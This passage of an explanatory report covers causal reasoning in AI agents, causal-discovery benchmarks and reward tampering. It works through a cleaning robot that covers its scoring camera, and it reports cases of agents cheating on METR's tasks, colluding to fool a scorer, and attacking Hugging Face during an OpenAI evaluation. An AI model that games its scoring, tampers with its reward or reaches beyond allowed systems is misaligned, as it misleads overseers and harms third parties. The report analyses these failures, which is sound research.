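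This intervention on the network's internal board could, like most real interventions, have side effects. The edited numbers may satisfy a complicated probe but differ from the original ones in other ways that affect the output. Later work makes this less of a worry. Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which only take a weighted sum of the internal numbers, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a finding that probably explains why. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so its record of a black disc changes from turn to turn. Once researchers knew this, a simple linear edit was enough to change the predicted moves.

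Other researchers have found the same thing in different networks. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even a single-layer network represents the board, and deeper networks represent it more strongly.

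Othello is an easy case for telling causes from correlates, though. The list of moves determines the position of every disc, so the network only had to work out the board from its input. The game has no unrecorded factor like the sunshine that made shorts a misleading guide to ice cream sales.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the behaviour of networks trained to predict the next turn of a taxi ride in Manhattan. They trained the networks on routes generated between the start and end points of real rides, giving them the start, the destination and the turns so far. The most accurate network, which was trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of being illegal, about a quarter of 30-turn rides would include an illegal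 turn.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the networks' routes implied, and it looked little like Manhattan. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes streets on the map with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads. When Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi to take detours, the networks' route planning broke down. They concluded that the networks' models of the city were incoherent.

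Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the network that had trained on random routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also moved the taxi on the internal map to a spot one turn from its destination, without changing the recorded route. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new spot. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when the edit was towards a random intersection.

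Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to errors in how the network represents the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position weakens, it can act as if the taxi were somewhere else. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Both were true at 0.1% of moments in familiar conditions and 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share that reached their destination despite detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

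So bad behaviour in unfamiliar conditions doesn't prove that a network lacks a good model, and a good internal model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The original diagnosis still seems right for the networks that trained on more purposeful routes:

| Routes in the training data | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Correct next intersection recovered | Reached destination despite detours |
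|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with some noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The last two networks were the same size, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the routes. A driver who always takes the best route turns left only where left is sensible, so the records show little about where the other turns lead. Random turns don't depend on where the driver wants to go, which makes them more like a coin flip in a trial. Li and colleagues' Othello network also did worse after training on games between experts, when 5.17% of its predictions were illegal, though it had far fewer of those games than of random ones.

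In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues published a similar study of planetary orbits. Their network predicted trajectories well but did not recover the force law that produces them. A network can continue an orbit without knowing the law, because enough of an ellipse determines the rest. But if a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly escape speed and would leave. A network that had learned only the shapes of orbits would wrongly predict that the planet stays in orbit.

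### From questions to experiments

Two early benchmarks by Zhijing Jin and colleagues test language models on causal problems stated in words. CLadder (2023) tests whether models understand ideas such as intervention and confounding, and Corr2Cause (2024) tests whether they can infer causes from stated correlations. A Corr2Cause question might involve two variables, A and C, that are uncorrelated with each other but both correlated with B. If there are no hidden causes and no exact cancellations, A and C must both affect B.

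Such benchmarks usually give the model all the evidence it needs. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead had models collect the evidence by requesting observations or experiments from a simulated system with 10 to 30 variables. On questions that named the comparison to make, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly in at least one set-up. Models that guessed without data were right about half the time.

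Someone looking for a lever usually has no such question to start from and has to decide which of many variables to test.

### CausalGame

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), language models design drones for dangerous missions. In the basic game, a model divides protection among seven components, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, but it sees the damage only on drones that come back. It then submits one design and a report explaining the choice, and the researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

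Most of the 14 scenarios use one of two traps. In the first, a working antenna gives off signals that attract the enemy, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets a storm destroy it. Most surviving drones therefore have damaged antennas, which wrongly suggests that the antenna needs more protection. In the second, radio interference causes the losses and is stronger in the zones where drones fly low. The model can't observe the interference at first, so the higher losses among low-flying drones suggest buying a better engine to fly higher. Raising altitude would be causal Goodhart, because altitude only correlates with survival in this game. The model should instead buy shielding and a signal filter.

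The best possible designs survive about 82% of the time, or 78% to 85% depending on the type of scenario. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0%. Giving every component the same protection achieved 52.7%, so the best model got about halfway from there to the optimum. Removing the bias towards surviving drones from the data raised the models' average from 63.8% to 72.5%.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary setting, 67.8% at "High" and 65.4% at "XHigh", and the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored 59.1% against 58.7% for the ordinary one. These differences are small compared with each model's variation of 4 to 10 points. However, XHigh is 1.4 points below the ordinary setting, so the differences are not all within one percentage point, as Chen and colleagues describe them.

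Three other language models scored the reports for causal understanding. Between 87% and 92% of runs got zero on each causal criterion. Chen and colleagues conclude that success and understanding are separate. Their most striking example is that both runs with near-optimal designs in the altitude scenarios scored zero on causal reasoning, but those two runs are only about 0.3% of the total. In the antenna scenarios, the average score for identifying the mechanism rose from 0.05 in the least successful runs to 0.42 in the most successful. The scoring models agreed only moderately on the causal criteria.

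Runs in which 75% to 85% of drones had survived during exploration give better evidence that understanding matters. When the agent's report explained the mechanism correctly, the final design did 3 points better on average than exploration had suggested. Otherwise it did 4.5 points worse. When an agent picks the best result from a few small batches, part of that result is luck, which won't carry over to 1,000 new drones. In about 10% of antenna runs, the agent tried a design with a suitably weak antenna but then abandoned it and submitted one with a stronger antenna.

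Some agents also found the answer without doing the experiments. In early runs, the software revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and agents that repeated the name in their reports had survival rates 18.5 points higher on average. Chen and colleagues removed the leak before collecting their main results.

### Do agents choose informative experiments?

Most of the models tested in CausalGame date from before the summer of 2026. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables whose names are random strings. It can buy observations, or experiments that set some of the variables, until its money runs out.

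Liu and colleagues gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results of experiments that varied one variable and held the rest fixed. It named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. When the experiments let the other variables respond, it did so in 9. In another test, they gave the model the true causal graph, and it only had to measure the size of each effect, but it never ran an experiment that held the other variables fixed.

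With 125 times the budget, the agent solved 78% of problems, up from 17%, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of them. Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5% of all errors to agents not collecting adequate evidence, rather than misreading the evidence they had.

This figure understates how well the agents find levers. In the gas grill, the gas cooks the meat only through the flame. An agent that turned up the gas, let the flame respond and reported that gas cooks meat would be marked wrong because gas isn't a direct cause, even though it had found a good lever. The scoring also counts a variable as untested if the agent worked out its effect from observations alone. Never testing a variable is the more worrying mistake, and it caused 69% of errors in systems without intermediate variables and 42% in systems with them.

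Some models run controlled experiments without being told to. Of six models given the same 15 problems, two ran about ten experiments per problem and the other four ran at most one. In a comparison of instructions, three models ran such experiments unprompted. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem, and the other two solved 60% and 53%. Three models that never ran them unprompted began to when Liu and colleagues gave them a written five-step procedure, and they then solved 87%, 73% and 40%. These models could carry out the right experiment but did not come up with it on their own, and even with the procedure two of them solved far fewer problems than Astra.

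### Repairing a failing system

The harder half of *ACED* comes closest to the problem in this report. A production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to produce less. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, and must recommend a fix. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best fix's improvement. The agent never sees the true goal, only a reported outcome that usually tracks it. In the "surrogate trap", one control changes the reported outcome without changing the goal.

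The table gives the share of working fixes for six of the nine types of problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 60 problems of each type. The two OpenAI models were tested on only six of each type, three times per problem, so their figures are much less certain.

| What misleads the agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control moves the reported outcome but not the goal | 72% | 78% | 72% |
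| A correlate with a common cause looks like a lever | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection filters the observed records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two independent causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models did fairly well on the surrogate trap, but this doesn't show that they noticed it. A control that improves the true goal would normally improve the reported outcome too, so an agent could find such a control without suspecting that another one was fake. The agents also weren't rewarded for raising the reported number.

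Across all nine types, GPT-6 Astra's fixes worked in 53% of cases, compared with about 51% for a simple program and 13% for choosing controls at random. The program takes one batch of observations, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, and tests the top three in both directions. It then searches for the best dose of the one or two that worked best in those tests.

The agents failed at different points. The two GPT-6 models made a helpful change to a control that affects the goal in almost 90% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 44%. But only about half of the GPT-6 runs tried a working fix, and those that didn't usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Nearly every agent that tried a working fix recommended it. Some of the failures may have had little to do with causal reasoning. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When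 they could see the full history, the share of problems where Astra gave both a working fix and a correct explanation rose from 41% to 56%.

Doing well at answering causal questions didn't predict doing well at repairing systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on the questions but almost never both repaired a system and explained the fault, while GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but among the weaker models on the questions.

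### Are language models causal parrots?

In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which may talk about causality without being causal themselves. A model's training text states many times that smoking causes cancer, so the model can repeat the claim without inferring it from data. High scores on questions about familiar subjects are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

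The newer benchmarks guard against models answering from what they have read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not have read which random strings cause which, so its 14 correct answers out of 15 must have come from the data. In ACED's repair problems, the controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so a model that relied on what it had read about greenhouses would often choose the wrong control. For the question half of ACED, they also replaced the names in 60 systems with meaningless labels and found no evidence that the original names had helped models guess.

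A defender of the objection could answer, probably correctly, that these models have memorised a method from textbooks instead of the facts. But an agent that carries out the method correctly on an unfamiliar system still learns which variables are causes there. The objection is stronger against models that know the method but don't use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could interpret a controlled experiment but didn't run one when it had the chance, and some models needed a written procedure to run one. ACED also found that only 55% of agents' working fixes came with a correct account of the mechanism, so agents could act correctly without being able to explain why.

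Most real problems lie between these invented systems and the familiar facts in textbooks. An agent that manages a real greenhouse will have read a lot about irrigation, most of it true. That may justify skipping some experiments, but not the one that would show that this greenhouse is different. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest building problems in which background knowledge narrows the search without giving the answer, which would test whether agents can tell which experiments they can skip.

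## Would a capable AI push on the goal or on the measure?

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he knew no good AI example of causal Goodhart and that such errors are easily avoided. He may have meant that AI systems rarely mistake a correlate of a goal for a cause of it. Tests of recent agents count against this, since even the best agents in ACED failed to repair about four in ten systems in which a correlate looked like a cause. Or he may have meant that an agent that understands the effects of its actions won't push on something that has no effect on its goal. The tests don't contradict this second claim, but it is close to a truism.

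Understanding causation may not stop a capable AI from pushing on the measure if the measure is what it is rewarded for. A sailor who wants fine weather and understands barometers leaves the needle alone. If a shipping company pays him for every hour that the barometer reads high, he will hold the needle up, because he knows this will get him paid. The company, not the sailor, makes the causal error, because it noticed that high readings went with fine weather and paid for the readings.

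### The argument

The worry about capable AI has the same structure, with three premises:

1. A capable agent learns what its actions cause.
2. It uses this knowledge to act on the causes of its own objective.
3. Its objective may differ from its designers' goal. It may be the measured reward, or something that went along with the reward during training.

If all three hold, an agent stops making mistakes about what causes its own objective to advance as it becomes more capable. The designers' goal improves only if the agent's easiest way to advance its objective also happens to advance that goal.

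This would probably count as adversarial Goodhart in Garrabrant's taxonomy, because the agent has its own aim. One of his examples is an AI that does what people want in training, while it lacks the power to do anything else, and later pursues something different. But the designers have also made the causal mistake. They saw reward and goal move together when nothing raised the reward except by advancing the goal, and then trained an agent to raise the reward.

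### When does an agent gain from controlling a variable?

*Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper by Everitt and others, uses causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an agent could gain from controlling. For an agent that makes a single decision, a variable X can be a useful means to its utility if and only if the diagram contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility

The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive. The agent can have this incentive only if such a path exists, and if one does, some choice of probabilities in the diagram creates the incentive.

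*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains instrumental control incentives with the example of a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn. He cares how green the grass is and his sprinkler affects it, so he has an incentive to control the grass. The weather also affects the grass, so he would gain from controlling the weather if he could. But his sprinkler doesn't affect the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it.

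They also define the incentive without mentioning paths, by splitting the agent's decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it by every other route. The agent has an incentive to control X if the first copy can change its utility.

Now take a company that wants clean floors and has a robot to clean them. A camera scores the floor from 0 to 10 every minute, and the robot's reward for an hour's work is the sum of the scores. The robot can scrub the floor, or it can put a picture of a spotless floor in front of the lens. The diagram has two paths:

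decision → floor → camera score → reward

decision → camera score → reward

The floor and the camera score both pass the test, but the floor affects the reward only through the score. If someone fixed the score at 5, scrubbing would earn the robot nothing extra, but if someone fixed the state of the floor, the robot could still raise its reward by changing the score. The measure therefore affects the reward more directly, and the goal matters to the robot only as one way of changing the measure.

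Suppose the floor starts with a score of 2. Scrubbing takes 30 minutes and raises the score to 8, so the robot earns 30 × 2 + 30 × 8 = 300 over the hour. A clumsy robot needs 50 minutes to reach the camera and put up the picture, which earns 50 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 200, so it scrubs. A better robot can put up the picture in 5 minutes, which earns 5 × 2 + 55 × 10 = 560. Scrubbing would earn it only 420, even if it could finish in 10 minutes. The better robot therefore earns nearly twice as much as the clumsy one but leaves the floor dirty.

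The company couldn't have predicted this from its old records. While the robots were clumsy, the camera score always matched the state of the floor, so the measure and the goal were perfectly correlated.

If the company mounts the camera where no robot can reach it, the arrow from decision to camera score disappears. Every remaining path from decision to reward goes through how clean the floor is, so a faster robot means a cleaner floor. But the arrow from camera score to reward remains, so the robot would still gain from reaching the camera if it found a way. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, accept that designers can isolate or encrypt the process that produces the reward, but they don't expect such defences to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. One of their hypothetical cases is a self-driving car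 that stops driving after it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have reached its destination.

An agent can also gain from controlling a person's opinions. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions. If the system is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, it can still learn what the user likes but gains nothing from changing it.

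### What the diagram leaves out

The criterion gives only a yes or a no. The clumsy robot and the better one have identical diagrams, though one scrubs and the other puts up the picture. To predict which action an agent will take, we need to know how much each action achieves and how much time or effort it takes.

If the robot steers by the same camera that scores the floor, covering the lens with a picture also blinds the robot, so it may do better to leave the lens clear. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward process use different sensors. A separate camera might make the score harder to tamper with, but a robot that can still tamper with it can do so without blinding itself.

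A missing causal path is better evidence about an agent's incentives than a path is, but it can still mislead when another part of the system adapts. In some training methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor only toward actions for which the critic predicts high reward. The actor's action affects the world, but no path leads from the state of the world to the prediction, so by the criterion the actor has no incentive to control the state. In practice it acts as if it had one, because the critic keeps adjusting its predictions to match the actual rewards.

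### Do trained agents pursue their reward?

In the diagram for the robot, the reward is what the robot is trying to increase. According to an influential objection from 2022, training with rewards does not normally produce an agent like that. The training algorithm uses reward as a signal to strengthen whatever led up to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen habits concerning rubbish and bins, because that is what the robot's network is dealing with at those moments.

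Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason not to press the button, since enough presses would make it care about the button instead and leave the rubbish where it is. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. They know the drug would feel good, but they don't want to become someone who wants it.

Training selects as strongly for wanting anything that always comes with reward as for wanting reward itself. This weakens the usual reply that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red thing in sight, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the square and seeking red things.

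This is a good objection to the claim that trained agents pursue the measured reward. It helps the designers much less, because it supports the other half of the third premise. On this view, an agent is likely to settle on some correlate of past reward before it comes to care about the reward itself. An agent that learned to seek red things knows how to find them, but it will walk past the right square if someone paints it blue.

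The objection was mainly about algorithms that strengthen habits without planning ahead. Critics reply that people plan important decisions using a model of the world, that any very capable agent will probably do the same, and that an agent which ranks its plans by predicted reward is pursuing reward. Unlike the rubbish robot, language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about reward in ways that training could strengthen. The researcher who raised the objection conceded this point in 2025 and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

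One experiment favours that prediction. Researchers at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming them, then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

People use "reward hacking" both for an agent that raises the reward signal for its own sake and for one that finds an unintended way to meet the task as written. For example, a model meant to write a working program may instead write one that returns the answers its tests expect. Most reported cases are of this second kind, which is compatible with the objection. From the designers' point of view, though, returning the expected answers pushes on the measure (passed tests) and bypasses the goal (a working program).

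The agent's actual objective does matter for predicting what it will do with new options. Suppose the cleaning robot trained with a machine that scrubbed and polished at once, and had no access to the camera or to the computer that recorded its rewards. Clean floors were always shiny and always scored well during training, so the robot might have ended up pursuing any of four things. The table shows which actions would advance each one once the robot has separate tools for scrubbing and polishing and access to the whole building.

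| What the robot pursues | Scrub the floor | Put a picture over the lens | Edit the reward record | Spread polish over the dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | Yes | No | No | No |
| A high camera score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A high recorded reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shiny floor | No | No | No | Yes |

All four robots would have behaved the same way in training. The company wants the robot in the first row, and the 2022 objection is mainly a reason to think the robot in the third row is less likely.

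### Which errors does training correct?

The premise that capable agents learn what their actions cause is only partly true of existing systems. The theorems behind it concern agents that cope with far more kinds of change than anyone has tested, and the benchmark results are mixed. An agent can also push on a measure without understanding much about what its actions cause. If it once covers the lens by accident and gets more reward, training will make it more likely to do so again.

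Training should also be better at removing causal errors that lower the agent's own reward than errors that hurt only the designers. When the DQN dog in Ashton's experiment pressed the barometer button, the mistake lowered its reward, so a better algorithm could find and remove it. The robot that covers the lens gets more reward than one that scrubs, so further training on the same reward strengthens the habit.

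People who doubt that more data can fix causal confusion predict that this confusion is least likely to stop AI systems from becoming highly competent, somewhat more likely to stop them from understanding human concepts, and most likely to stop them from *reasoning* with those concepts. If they are right, a system could become good at getting results while still confused about which results people wanted. It might competently bring about changes that don't even raise the reward it was trained on, as a robot does when it polishes over the dirt in front of a working camera.

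Others answered that causal confusion is mostly a problem of capability. Companies have every reason to fix it, and a system that didn't know what causes what would hardly count as highly capable. This seems right about confusion over how the world works. A robot that thought polish removed dirt would soon fail at its job, and someone would notice. But the shine-seeking robot knows what polish does. It learned to seek shine because every floor in its training was both clean and shiny.

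The company could still correct it by training it on floors that are clean but dull and floors that are dirty but shiny, with a camera that can tell them apart. Someone would first have to think of shine as a possible problem, like answer length when reward models score chatbots. The score would also have to rate the new floors correctly. The errors most likely to last are those that keep the score high, and the designers may have no other way to check.

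### Agents that act on their scoring

Recent evaluations include many examples of behaviour that fits the middle rows of the table. In June, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software (METR, 2026). OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the results before publication, so the post may have left things out, but there is little reason to doubt a finding that embarrasses OpenAI.

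METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half of the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts the test.

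The cheating thus spoiled the time horizon as a measure of the model's capability, as well as the task scores as a measure of finished work. METR can count cheating as failure only when it detects it. The 11.3-hour figure will be too high if some cheating went unnoticed, and too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it was caught cheating.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a post about the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then worked together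 for several days to get its scorer to accept the results. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating at the time.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to understand how the scorer worked. If so, the agents avoided a barometer-style error, because they treated the scorer as the thing that determined their result and put sustained effort into learning how it responded. Someone looking for a real lever would do much the same.

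The incident is weaker evidence about what the agents ultimately pursue. Agents that cared about the reward signal, about passing this evaluation, or about finishing an assigned task by any available route could have behaved like this. Their written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model that writes "this will get a higher reward" may care about reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, be repeating how people write about AI, or just mean "this will do the job". noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the records need checking.

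One incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The evaluation tested hacking, so looking for weaknesses in software was close to the agents' assigned task, and an agent running a greenhouse might never try to tamper with its thermometer. But METR's result came from ordinary software tasks. Together, the two cases are good evidence that current agents sometimes push on the measure when they can reach it, whatever the reason.

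### If the agent's objective is the designers' goal

Causal skill is not bad in itself, and it would help if the company managed to give the robot a clean floor as its objective. Covering the lens would then leave the objective at 2, while scrubbing would raise it to 8. The more the robot knew about cameras, the less likely it would be to cover the lens. By contrast, a robot that mistook the camera score for the cleanliness of the floor might cover the lens and consider the job done. Similarly, a medical agent that aimed at longer lives, and understood why raising HDL may not lengthen them, would be less likely than the doctors of 2005 to expect much from torcetrapib.

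Richens and Everitt showed that a causal model is enough to choose well under a new payoff, and this holds no matter whose payoff it is. The case for optimism therefore depends on the AI's objectives, and it has some support. Developers can tell language models in words what they want, and models trained to follow instructions do so in many situations that their training didn't cover. Few people expected this to work so well. But the models that METR and OpenAI tested had also learned to follow instructions.

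A nearly right objective may not be good enough, because an optimiser may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A robot whose objective includes clean floors but not the condition of the carpets could do more damage if it is capable than if it is clumsy.

Designers may also be able to use an agent's causal knowledge without first giving it the right objective. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its latest observation. A robot that has just put a picture over the lens knows that the floor is still dirty, so under the proposal it would keep earning 2 a minute, or 120 for the hour, against 300 for scrubbing. A better world model now helps the company, since a robot that forgot about the picture would believe what it saw and collect the full 10 a minute.

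The proposal works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly, even though further training can change how the agent represents them. The agent must sometimes be able to see the true state of the floor to correct its beliefs. It must also gain nothing from altering the part of itself that forms them. Everitt and colleagues show that one agent design meets this last condition if the reward function is fixed and the beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. They left practical algorithms and tests to later work.

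These designs deal with agents that tamper with the reward process, but they leave open how to specify a good reward. For example, if the company rewarded the robot for believing that the floor was shiny, the robot would spread polish over the dirt, and its belief would be correct.
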